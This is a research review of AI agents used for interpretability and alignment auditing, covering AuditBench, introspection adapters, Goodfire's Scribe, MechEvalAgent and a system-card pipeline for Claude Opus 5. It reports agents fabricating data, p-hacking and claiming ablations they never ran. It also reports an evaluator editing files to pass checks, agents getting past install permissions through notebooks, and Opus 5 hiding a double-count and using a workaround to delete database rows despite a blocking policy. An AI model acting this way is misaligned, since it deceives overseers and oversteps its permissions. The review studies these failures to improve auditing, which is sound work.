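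The judge in the second test knows the answer, which makes clues much easier to recognise. A tool can therefore pass that test and still be of little use to someone who doesn't know what to look for. Likewise, the programming feature looks like an obvious giveaway to a human reader only after they learn what the model was trained to do.

Only the underuse explanation is supported by something close to an experiment, the comparison of plain and scaffolded tools. The other two rest mainly on reading the agent's transcripts. They are plausible, but they come without a count of the failures each one explains. Sheshadri and colleagues expect tool design to matter less as agents improve, which is reasonable for an agent that runs on a small model.

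### Training a model to report its own behaviour

Another approach is to make the subject model describe itself. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, did this with an adapter, a small set of added weights. They trained one adapter on hundreds of versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each already trained to have a known behaviour, so that each version described its own behaviour when asked. They then attached the adapter to models that weren't used to train it.

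On AuditBench, with the same agent and scoring, the adapter raised the average success rate to 59 per cent, compared with 53 per cent for the next-best tool and 44 per cent for the best white-box tool. Those baselines differ from the ones in the corrected version of AuditBench, where scaffolded text completion alone reaches 58.0 per cent. The adapter's lead may therefore be smaller than it appears, and only a new run on the corrected models would show whether it is. When asked directly, without an agent, 50 of the 56 models correctly described their behaviour at least some of the time.

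AuditBench suits this method well, because all its models come from the same original Llama that the adapter was trained on. Performance fell when Shenoy and colleagues tested behaviours already in the original model. For two behaviours, a model with the adapter gave a correct description in 22 and 26 per cent of its answers when the behaviour was new, and in 8 and 10 per cent when the original model already had it. An auditor of a newly developed model, with no earlier version to compare it to, faces a situation more like the second case.

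They also tried the adapter on an open copy of the model from the auditing game. With the adapter, the model described 16 of the 52 biases, compared with 2 without it, but its descriptions never included their cause, the aim of pleasing reward models. The agent with 139 behaviours had similarly found some of the symptoms but not the cause.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that trains a model a little further on a suspected behaviour, changing only 3 to 25 per cent of its weights. This makes the behaviour more noticeable in models that already have it, which distinguishes them from models that don't. The tests include seven AuditBench models. Because the auditor must first name a behaviour to train on, the method seems better suited to checking a hypothesis than to forming one. The agent would still have to form the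 right hypothesis, which is the hardest of the three problems.

### Stronger backbones

Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when Sheshadri and colleagues chose it, so the white-box tools might do better with an agent that reads their output more carefully. The best evidence on this comes from a different task in *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), which used behaviours that nobody had planted, collected with the CHIVE pipeline.

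In one example, a small Google model, Gemma-3-27B, was tested on a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. In 26 of 30 attempts, it gave the range of `randomNum(10, 2)` as 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. When CHIVE renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`, the model made this mistake in 1 of 30 attempts, so it had apparently relied on the names instead of the arithmetic.

Karvonen and colleagues had strong models read the original conversation and predict whether such an edit would change the behaviour. Some of these predictors could also make up to five calls to a white-box tool: an activation oracle, SAE features, or a natural-language autoencoder, which writes a description of an activation. The tools didn't improve the predictions of Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. They still didn't help after Claude Fable 5 spent a night improving the prompts and settings for each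 tool.

The predictors paid attention to the tools and changed their answers as a result. The tools' output sometimes helped, for example by revealing an association the subject model had memorised, but in other cases it misled them, and the two effects cancelled out. The output usually included both the thing that the edit would change and the behaviour, but not the causal link between them. Among edits that changed the behaviour, this link appeared in the autoencoder's output in only 0.6 per cent of cases.

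These results suggest that a better backbone won't by itself make such tools useful, but the task differs from AuditBench because the predictor already knows the behaviour and has a conversation that shows it. The auditing agent has to discover the behaviour, and SAE features and oracles helped there when they revealed a topic that hadn't come up in any conversation. Karvonen and colleagues also barred tools that change the model, including steering and activation patching, because using them could come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor was supposed to guess.

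Newer models also seem to have some trouble turning evidence into a good report. *how good are slop vestigators*, a September 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, uses a test called MessageBoardAuditBench (unrelated to AuditBench) to score models on the audit reports they write about a body of data. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average, 51.5 per cent, although it often switched to the older Opus 4.8 partway through a run. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.6 per cent and the newer GPT-6 Astra only 38.4. Astra scored low partly because it left out findings it had made. When asked for a longer, 5,000-word report, its coverage of the findings rose by 6 points, the largest improvement of any model in the test.

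## Agents in open-ended interpretability research

AuditBench can count an agent's successes because its makers know which behaviour each model has. In ordinary research, nobody knows the answer beforehand, so the evidence about agents comes mostly from their users and from attempts to check an agent's work by rerunning it.

Interpretability seems a good field for such agents because most experiments need only a model and some computing power, and anyone can test a claim about a component by ablating it. One of the researchers behind MechEvalAgent, the evaluator that re-runs agents' work, called it a "dream problem" for them in a talk titled *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*.

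### An agent with a live notebook

Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* (2025) describes several months of work with Scribe, an agent the company built to run interpretability experiments. Scribe connects a language model to a Jupyter notebook, a document where researchers write and run code in short blocks called cells. The agent writes a cell, runs it, gets back text, images or an error message, and decides what to run next. Scribe began as an assistant that worked in conversation with a researcher, and Goodfire later built a version that runs experiments unsupervised.

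Goodfire says its biggest lesson was to give agents a notebook. Most coding agents write whole programs and run them from start to finish, so if a program loads a large model and then crashes on a trivial mistake, the agent has to load the model again. A notebook keeps the model in memory, so the agent can correct one cell and continue. It also keeps the code, results and notes in one file, which makes the work easier to review. Agents without notebooks left behind near-duplicate files with names like `run_analysis_fixed_parallel.py`. Goodfire gives no measured comparison, but its reasons are practical and plausible.

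Notebooks also create a security problem. When permission settings stopped agents from installing software through the command line, some found they could run the same command from the notebook.

### What Scribe did well

In an early trial, Goodfire gave Scribe some example code, the genome of the bacterium *E. coli*, and an SAE for Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences. The only instruction was to "find interesting SAE features" related to known biological concepts. Scribe returned several, including feature 2812, which is active on regions that contain ribosomal RNA, part of the cell's machinery for making proteins. Researchers from Goodfire and the Arc Institute had already found this feature and included it in the Evo 2 preprint.

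This is the best-confirmed of Goodfire's examples, because people had already found the same feature. But Goodfire doesn't say whether the preprint could have been in the training data of the agent's underlying model, or whether the agent's other features were valid when checked.

In another trial, Scribe found a direction in a vision transformer's weights that researchers could remove to reduce unwanted memorisation. It also looked for the sets of neurons that let GPT-2 recite the digits of pi, to learn how redundantly the model stores them. Scribe had less choice in a fourth example, because Goodfire's researchers had already chosen the experiment. They asked it to steer the image generator Flux using the difference between the model's activations on smiling and frowning faces, and it did so successfully.

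Goodfire's case reports show that an agent given a vague instruction can find a real feature in a model of DNA. The reports can't establish how often this happens, because Goodfire chose the examples and doesn't count the runs that led nowhere. The company also released a set of interpretability tasks, but it warns that they aren't formal benchmarks.

### Errors on the side of optimism

Goodfire's list of failures may be more useful than its successes, since a company has little reason to invent them. A programmer can run tests to see whether software works, but research has no equivalent, so an agent has to judge for itself whether a result is right and when to stop. Goodfire found that agents lean toward optimism, and describes three forms of it:

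- Shortcutting. An agent that couldn't download a dataset or fix a bug sometimes made up data showing the trend it expected.
- P-hacking. An agent described an F1 score of 0.5 as "meaningful signal", although random guessing gets about that on a balanced yes-or-no task. Agents also built a write-up around the one input in a hundred that gave a positive result.
- "Eureka"-ing. A bug produced perfect accuracy, and the agent reported a breakthrough.

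Only the first involves inventing results. The other two start from real output, so checking a report's numbers against the notebook would not catch them.

Goodfire's main remedy is a second model that critiques the experiment during or after the run. In one case, GPT-5 found an error in experiment code that Claude Sonnet 4 had written. Goodfire doesn't measure how many errors these critics catch, and says human checking is still the main bottleneck.

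It also recommends running several agents on the same open question, because agreement counts as replication and a useful finding from just one agent makes the effort worthwhile. Agreement is weaker evidence when all the agents use the same backbone, since they may make the same mistake. As with pooling agents in the auditing game, someone also has to recognise the useful result, and keeping only the most exciting of ten reports is a form of p-hacking.

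Goodfire is less concerned about unreviewed results than about unreviewed software because unchecked experiments don't stop researchers from working on related questions, though this holds only until someone builds on one of them.

### Checking research by running it

*The Story is Not the Science* tries to automate this checking with MechEvalAgent, which runs on Claude Code and uses Scribe's notebooks. The agent receives a research project's plan, code, data and report, and marks each item on a checklist as pass or fail.

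| Dimension | What MechEvalAgent checks |
|---|---|
| Coherence | Conclusions match the recorded results, the code follows the plan, effects are large enough to matter, choices have reasons, and results come with error bars or similar. For agents' work, also whether the project did what the prompt asked |
| Reproducibility | Each block of code runs, computes what it should, and isn't redundant. A new session can repeat the experiment and reach the same conclusions, with numbers within 5 per cent |
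| Generalisability | The finding holds for at least one example on a new model and one new piece of data, and any new method works on a similar task |

During replication, the agent can't see the original report, because it might copy the conclusions instead of testing them. A separate agent then compares the two sets of results. MechEvalAgent evaluates each project three times, and an item passes only if it passes all three times.

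The researchers examined 30 projects. In ten, an agent built on Scribe tried to replicate published work, including the indirect-object and greater-than circuits. In ten more, it investigated open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm or maps a misspelled word to the correct one. The last ten were code repositories that people had written for research papers.

### How often claims, code and results disagreed

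More than 90 per cent of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80 per cent failed at least one coherence check. These figures overstate the problems, because many of the failures were ordinary programming errors that the agent fixed a few cells later. Others were for repeating a block of code instead of writing a function, which the human reviewers usually didn't count as a fault.

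The five consistency checks say more about whether the claims were sound.

| Check | Projects that failed |
|---|---|
| Results come with a measure of uncertainty | 80% |
| The code follows the plan | 23.3% |
| Choices and conclusions are justified | 23.3% |
| Effects are large enough to matter | 6.7% |
| Conclusions match the recorded results | About 3% |

The last figure is calculated from the published average of 27.3 per cent for the five checks. It represents one project in 30, presumably the indirect-object replication in which the agent claimed strong support from a circuit with negative performance. So conclusions that plainly contradicted the agent's own results seem to have been rare, and weakly supported conclusions were much more common. None of the 20 agent-run projects reported uncertainty adequately, compared with six of the ten human ones.

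The true number of contradictions is probably higher, because a human reviewer found one that MechEvalAgent missed. An agent studying multilingual instructions had reported a neuron's value of +0.13 as applying to the whole task, but it came from the translation part alone. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* also mentions agents that claimed to have run ablation studies when their code showed they had not.

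Some disagreements appeared only when MechEvalAgent ran the code. In a replication of the acronym circuit, the research agent reported a correlation of 0.66, but the new run gave 0.72. The original code had used only the first 20 examples, which the report didn't mention. This shortcut made the result look slightly worse.

The agent made a more serious error in a project on how models recognise unanswerable questions. It ablated its proposed circuit and, as a control, some random components. Ablating the circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of ablating the random components, but the agent claimed that the circuit was important.

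The human repositories had faults too. One lacked the code for two experiments reported in the paper, and another contained a notebook that wouldn't open. On average, human projects passed 78.9 per cent of the checks, replications 75.0 per cent and open-ended projects 75.7 per cent. The gap is small, but the comparison is rough because MechEvalAgent checked the human projects against fewer items.

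### How far to trust the evaluator

Three members of the research team applied the same checklist by hand, with one person reviewing each project. MechEvalAgent agreed with them more than 80 per cent of the time, but high agreement is easy to reach because most checks pass. The reviewers flagged 87 problems over the 30 projects, or about three per project. If each problem is one failed item on a list of about 20, an evaluator that passed everything would also have agreed more than 80 per cent of the time.

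MechEvalAgent caught 67 of the 87 problems that human reviewers found. It also raised 51 that they had missed, mostly in reproducibility and generalisability, which take a person longest to check. A human review took 2.2 hours on average, while MechEvalAgent usually reviewed an agent's project in under 30 minutes. The reviewers rated its judgements above 4.7 out of 5, but this is weaker evidence than the problem counts because they had helped to build it.

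Agreement fell to about 45 per cent on average when MechEvalAgent could read only the report, or could read the code but not run it. Part of the drop came from MechEvalAgent failing work it could not check, so the figure doesn't mean that reading alone gives the wrong answer half the time.

The evaluator also showed some of the optimism it was meant to catch. In early runs, it sometimes edited a project's source files to justify a pass, although its prompt forbade this. The researchers then restricted its file access and used version control to detect changes. Claude Code still tended to treat any ambiguity in the checklist as a reason to pass an item, and sometimes altered code it was supposed to copy exactly. Generalisability was the easiest dimension to pass, because one example was enough and the evaluator could try up to three models or datasets.

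A method like this can reveal a claim that the experiment doesn't support. It doesn't show whether the experiment was worth doing, or whether a different one would have overturned the explanation. Still, it examines the research process, which scores for replicated circuits don't measure.

### Developers' use on their own models

AI developers have begun to report using agents on models that they intend to release. Bricken and colleagues write in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* that their red-teaming agent found behaviours, including a "spiritual bliss" state, that Anthropic describes in the system card for Claude 4, the testing report published with the model. The agent worked through conversation and didn't look at the model's internals.

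In other work, researchers ran the interpretability tools themselves. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes OpenAI's use of SAE features to study the causes of misaligned answers. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it experimented with activation oracles and with attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another as the model produces an answer.

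Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 described an agent, itself a version of Claude, that examines the model's internals. Anthropic gave the agent transcripts of Opus 5 at work and a natural-language autoencoder to describe the activations at each token. It told the agent to look for places where the model's internal representations seemed inconsistent with its stated reasoning or contained more than its visible behaviour showed. Anthropic had used the same kind of pipeline on its two previous models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

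The transcripts were ones that Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged as concerning, mostly from an early version of Opus 5. Claude then grouped the agent's findings into themes, and people reviewed the output. Six themes stood out:

- The model represented its task as having a grader or a hidden test.
- It represented an action as destructive or out of scope while taking it.
- It classed a request as an attempt to manipulate it without saying so.
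- It represented invented facts as invented.
- It represented writing notes to memory as self-preservation.
- It represented the user as having approved a destructive action when the user had not.

In an example of the first theme, Opus 5 noticed while checking expenses that two rules applied to the same receipt, so adding both charges would count it twice. In its visible reasoning, it planned to include both and mention the overlap. At the same tokens, the autoencoder's descriptions included "the grader likely won't care", although nothing in the prompt mentioned a grader. The final report gave the double-counted total and did not mention the overlap.

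In an example of the last theme, a policy blocked the model from deleting rows in a live database. The model considered handing the job back to the user but used a workaround instead. The descriptions from just before it acted suggested that it believed the user had already approved.

### What the internal evidence adds

Comparing Opus 5's reasoning with its final expense report is enough to show that the promised note was missing. The agent added a possible motive, which is harder to confirm. Anthropic describes no experiment on these cases that tests whether the thought of a grader caused the omission. Editing the prompt and sampling again, as CHIVE does, could test this, for instance by stating that nobody will grade the task. The agent only read the model's activations, so it is a limited kind of interpretability agent, closer to the first half of HyVE's loop than to the whole loop.

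The descriptions can also be wrong. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's card for an earlier model, Mythos Preview, warns that this type of tool may make things up. Anthropic puts more trust in a concept that appears consistently at many positions. Another reason for caution is that such descriptions did not help predictors in Anthropic's CHIVE experiments.

The first theme has some independent support. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published two months earlier, reported that the model tended to reason about how its outputs would be graded. But Anthropic therefore had reason to expect the finding. A critic on the forum LessWrong argues in *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* that the evaluators come largely from the same family as the model they evaluate, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. In the Opus 5 pipeline, Claude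 was the subject, the investigator and the model that sorted the findings.

The themes also come without rates. Since the agent saw mainly transcripts that had already raised concern, even a full count would not show how often Opus 5 thinks about a grader in ordinary use.

### What human review can confirm

Human review of the findings helps, but a reviewer's favourable opinion can prove little. One study shows this, though it used a fixed pipeline instead of an agent. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, and looked for changes in its behaviour during training. Some hypotheses about these changes came from SAE features and others from language-model summaries of the games.

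Three experts rated the hypotheses, and those from summaries scored well for helpfulness. The researchers then showed judge models two short extracts, one from early in training and one from late, and asked which came first, with and without a hypothesis. Only 3 of the 14 hypotheses from summaries significantly improved the answers, compared with 26 of 29 based on groups of related SAE features. The test favours feature-based hypotheses, because a 250-token extract can show a change in wording but not a betrayal planned over several turns.

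Even so, when Yan and colleagues tested hypotheses on people, they found that some SAE features that looked interesting and helpful, and most of the hypotheses from summaries, could be "worse than useless". A reviewer therefore can't confirm an agent's explanation just by finding it convincing. Still, adding the findings to an untrained agent's instructions raised its score in the game by 14.2 per cent.

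## Whether agents do better than one-shot explanation

The Diplomacy experiment showed that a convincing explanation can still be useless, so judging an agent fairly requires comparing it with a method that uses less compute on the same task. At least nine studies have compared an agent with a method that explains its subject in a single pass.

| Study | What the one-shot method received | Measure | Result |
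|---|---|---|---|
| FIND | The same ten inputs and outputs as the agent | A judge matches the description to the function's behaviour | Agent ahead on relations, 0.92 to 0.74; tie on entities at 0.89 |
| MAIA | Top-activating images | Accuracy of a classifier built from the neurons each method kept | Agent, 0.837 to 0.690 |
| SAIA | Top-scoring images | GPT-4 picks the description closer to the truth | Agent, in about 60% of choices |
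| SAGE | Top-activating texts | Share of new sentences that activate the feature | Agent, 0.59 to 0.30 |
| InterpAgent | Top-activating texts | Average rank on seven metrics | A refined label first for 64–83% of features, with up to four refined labels against one |
| Parkhamchuk and Payne | Activating texts | Average of three label scores | One-shot, 83.8 to 81.6 |
| DAFI | Words that amplifying the feature makes more likely | Output score | Agent, 66.7% to 27.8% |
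| Haklay and colleagues | Output of the agent's tools on ten prompts | Agreement with published analyses | Tie |
| Minder and colleagues | Activation differences, as for the agent | Share of models whose fine-tuning topic it found | Agent, 91% to 82% |

The SAGE figures are averages over the twelve layers tested.

### Why the results differ

Agents clearly outperform one-shot explanation when the one-shot method sees only top-activating examples and the score depends on new inputs. SAGE is the clearest example, because a sentence written from an over-broad label often fails to activate the feature. MAIA's dog-breed test was similar, since its new inputs were dogs on unfamiliar backgrounds.

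The agents' advantage is smaller when the score uses existing text. On predictive accuracy, SAGE led by only 0.71 to 0.64 on average. Parkhamchuk and Payne scored their agent mostly on whether a language model could use its label to recognise activating text, and it did slightly worse than the one-shot library Delphi. A broad label loses few points on such tests unless the texts include near misses.

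Agents mostly lose their advantage when the one-shot method also receives experimental results. Haklay and colleagues' two systems tied, and in FIND ten well-chosen inputs were enough for the one-shot method to tie on entities. However, GPT-4 gained a lot from running its own experiments on FIND's relations, and Minder and colleagues' agent gained 9 points from five prompts.

DAFI is also an exception, because Token Change already uses the effects of amplifying a feature. DAFI's output score before refinement was close to Token Change's, so most of its lead came from its refinement loop. But that loop is meant to raise the same score.

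### Four differences between an agent and a one-shot method

An agent usually gathers more evidence than a one-shot method, writes more candidate answers, uses more computation, and chooses its own experiments. Any of these could explain why an agent does better, and few studies vary only one of them.

Minder and colleagues' study is the clearest test of whether more evidence helps. Their activation differences helped an agent far more than 50 prompts did. FIND also suggests that evidence matters, since a one-shot method with ten good examples beat an agent that started with none. MAIA's tool ablations show that the kind of evidence matters too, because removing generated images hurt it badly on CLIP but not on ResNet-152.

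Better evidence can also be found without an agent. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* describes a search for "close negative sentences", which resemble the activating sentences but don't activate the feature. For the "can't" feature, one example is a sentence containing "won't". SAGE has a language model write such sentences, but a similarity search can find some of them by following a fixed rule.

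A refinement loop can also partly make up for poor starting evidence. Liu and colleagues started DAFI from either Neuronpedia's examples or a search over single tokens, and refinement cut the gap between the two input scores from 9.4 points to 2.9.

The best evidence on whether agents do better only because they generate more candidate answers is that SAIA beat ten independent agents, which also had many attempts. SAGE's ablation changed only the number of starting hypotheses, and going from five to fifteen added just 0.019 to its predictive accuracy.

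None of the nine studies tested the simplest alternative, which is to write several one-shot labels and keep the best, so InterpAgent's win rates are hard to interpret. Extra one-shot labels would probably fix some errors, such as bad wording or a missed pattern, but leave others. If every example contains "can't", five labels written from those examples will all lack evidence about other words, and a test without near misses won't show which label is right.

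Liu and colleagues ran Claude Code on the same 25 features with two budgets. With the limited budget, it passed all the tests on 2 features. With no limit, it passed them all on 19, using an average of 194 turns per feature and as many as 52.9 million tokens on one feature. More computation clearly helped, but Claude Code was instructed to continue until the tests passed, so a longer run also gave it more chances to pass by luck.

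More computation doesn't help every model. With GPT-4o mini, InterpAgent used 23 times as many tokens as the one-shot method, yet the one-shot label ranked first about twice as often as expected by chance.

Haklay and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of letting an agent choose its own experiments, because both of their systems had the same underlying model and the same kinds of tools. The agent chose its prompts and experiments, the one-shot system got a fixed set, and neither did better. In AuditBench, scripts had a second model write prompts in bulk, and these beat the auditing agent's own prompts by 17 to 23 points. That comparison is less clean because the scripts also produced far more text. Claude Code, which was free to investigate circuits in any order, wrote worse descriptions than HyVE, which used the same model but followed a fixed sequence of steps.

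The best evidence for letting agents choose their own experiments comes from outside interpretability. In Geng and colleagues' study, GPT-4o did worse when it was given the data from an earlier run than when it chose the queries itself, though it also didn't get the written analysis that accompanied those queries.

Together, these studies give little evidence that letting agents choose their own experiments by itself improves explanations. But they used Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, and newer models may choose better experiments.

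### What a whole layer would cost

The table shows published per-feature averages multiplied by 16,000, the approximate number of features in a typical SAE for one layer of Gemma-2-2B. The totals apply if the averages hold for the whole layer and each feature gets one attempt. They exclude the cost of running the subject model.

| Method | Per feature | 16,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot label, GPT-4o mini | 1 call, 727 tokens, $0.0002 | 12 million tokens, about $3 |
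| InterpAgent, GPT-4o mini | 13 calls, 16,867 tokens, $0.0061 | 270 million tokens, about $98 |
| DAFI | 0.76 million tokens | 12 billion tokens |
| SAGE | 0.80 million tokens | 13 billion tokens |
| Claude Code, no limit | 13.3 million tokens | 213 billion tokens |

The first two rows come from measurements on 26 features in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*. They make an agent look cheap, but they use GPT-4o mini, the backbone that gained least from refinement. The paper lists GPT-5.4 at about 67 times the price, so with the same number of tokens, InterpAgent would cost about $0.41 per feature and $6,500 for the layer. The paper projects only $0.12 per feature for GPT-5.4, but its projection for GPT-4o mini is a third of the measured cost, so the higher figure seems safer.

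The other rows come from Liu and colleagues. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, DAFI would cost about $12,000 for the layer and Claude Code about $213,000. The actual cost could be lower because agents resend much of the same text at every step, and many providers charge less for repeated input.

Time matters less because the features can be explained in parallel. InterpAgent took 176 seconds per feature, so the whole layer would take 33 days one feature at a time, or about eight hours with 100 running at once.

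At its average rate, Haklay and colleagues' agent would need 72,000 rounds and 227,000 tool calls for 16,000 components. The largest circuit they studied, with 64 heads, would take about 290 rounds. Using an agent is therefore practical for a circuit, and the amount of computation becomes a problem only for whole dictionaries.

### A cheap first pass, then an agent

One way to cut the cost is to write a one-shot label for every feature, test the labels cheaply, and give only some of the features to an agent. The total is

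$$N\,(c_1 + s + p\,c_2)$$

where *N* is the number of features, *c₁* the cost of a one-shot label, *s* the cost of testing it, *p* the share of features that go to the agent, and *c₂* the agent's cost per feature. If DAFI studied 5 per cent of the layer, or 800 features, it would use about 600 million tokens instead of 12 billion. The one-shot labels would add only 12 million, so *s* and *p* decide the total.

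This makes most sense when somebody needs only a few features, as in *AnyBottle*, where the classifier uses a few dozen. It also makes sense when one-shot labels are usually good enough. In DAFI's 250-feature experiment, refinement improved the weaker half of the input score for only 35 per cent of features and left it unchanged for 64 per cent, but it improved the output score for 70 per cent. A first pass therefore seems more adequate for describing what triggers a feature than what the feature does, and someone who needs to know the effects will probably need to use an agent on many more features.

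The test has to pick out the bad labels, and detection scores alone can miss them. A test that relied on those scores would have passed Delphi's narrow "so far" label and never sent the feature to an agent. A better test would also try inputs just outside each label, as DAFI's boundary test does, to catch labels that are too narrow.

The first pass could take even less compute. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) inserts a feature's decoder direction (the vector that the autoencoder adds back when the feature is active) into a language model and trains the model's later layers to describe it. The trained model needs no activating texts. Meng and colleagues report that it can explain features it wasn't trained on and features from separately trained autoencoders, and that a small adapter extends it to features from other language models. Its explanations are still one-shot, so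 they would need the same screening.

Collecting the evidence for a whole layer takes little computation, because one pass through Neuronpedia's 4.7 million tokens of text covers every feature. DAFI's token search needs less computation than that pass only for up to about 50 features. This threshold is rough, because only 5 of the 100 features in the experiment needed follow-up searches.

### What the scores leave out

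The scores may understate what agents add, partly because they can miss useful counterexamples. Neuronpedia labeled a feature in GPT-OSS-20B as mentions of land-based contexts, such as habitats, ecosystems and animals. Han and colleagues report that SAGE found the feature responds to the word "terrestrial" and the fragment "restrial". The two labels make opposite predictions for a sentence about forest animals that doesn't contain the word. If the held-out texts have no such sentence, both labels could score well.

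In a similar example from DAFI, the first explanation of one feature failed every test, partly because it mixed the idea of adding with words for supplements. After five rounds, DAFI described the feature as words for adding in several languages, and explicitly excluded "extra" and "supplementary". Those exclusions would be useful to someone who plans to steer the feature.

Agents also leave a record. InterpAgent logs its prompts, metrics and interventions, and SAGE keeps each hypothesis with its test sentence and the resulting activation. Anyone who doubts the "can't" label can rerun the "won't" test, whereas a reader of a one-shot label can check only the original examples. The record is useful only if the tests are, though, and a log of the 45 rewordings by Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent would not be informative.

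A third benefit is that agents such as InterpAgent and SAGE can report several meanings for one feature, though averaged scores give little credit for this. In *Multi-shot AutoInterp*, agents revise their explanations by testing them on new inputs. The paper suggests that some features may seem impossible to interpret only because people and models usually get a single attempt at explaining them. If so, a low one-shot score is a reason to study a feature further rather than discard it.

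### A comparison that would settle the question

Comparisons with equal budgets are hard to find. Liu and colleagues came closest when they limited Claude Code to DAFI's token use, but Claude Code always completed its first round and still used four times as many tokens as DAFI. Both systems are agents, so even equal budgets would not have shown whether an agent beats one-shot labels. The token budget of one InterpAgent run is enough for 23 one-shot labels, and DAFI's is enough for about 1,000, not counting the tokens needed to test the labels and choose among them.

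A decisive experiment would use the same backbone throughout and compare five conditions. All except the first would have the same token budget.

| Condition | What the backbone does |
|---|---|
| Single label | Reads top-activating examples and writes one label |
| Many labels | Writes labels from the same examples until the budget runs out, then tests them and keeps the best |
| Scripted tests | Also reads results from a fixed set of experiments, including weak activations, near misses and steering |
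| Borrowed tests | Reads the experiments and results from another agent's run on the same feature, but runs none |
| Free agent | Chooses and runs its own experiments |

If many labels beat a single label, the gain comes from extra attempts and computation. Any further gain from scripted tests comes from evidence. Comparing borrowed tests with the free agent would show whether the agent benefits from controlling the experiments or only from the data they produce. The borrowed tests should come with the other agent's written reasoning, to avoid the problem in Geng and colleagues' study.

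The final score should not resemble any test that the systems use on themselves, since SAGE and DAFI each did best on measures close to their own tests. People, or a model from a different family than the backbone, should write the test inputs in advance. The inputs should include near misses and ordinary text with strong, weak and zero activations, and a separate test should check predictions about steering. Each system should submit one label, because a list of ten guesses doesn't test whether it can choose the best one. Some components should also have known answers, such as FIND's functions or InterpBench's circuits, to show whether the winning labels are correct or only score well.

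*Pando* (2026), a benchmark for interpretability methods, already follows part of this design. Every method starts with the same ten queries and answers from the subject model, so differences between methods can't come from one having seen better examples. The tools then provide different evidence, such as a score for how much each word affected the answer, or the logit lens's predictions at each layer. *Pando* measures accuracy on held-out cases.

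The experiment would need about 230 features to detect a 10-point difference in pass rates four times out of five, if the two conditions' labels got different pass/fail results for 30 per cent of features. With DAFI's budget per feature, it would take about 700 million tokens, or 6 per cent of what DAFI would use to explain the layer.
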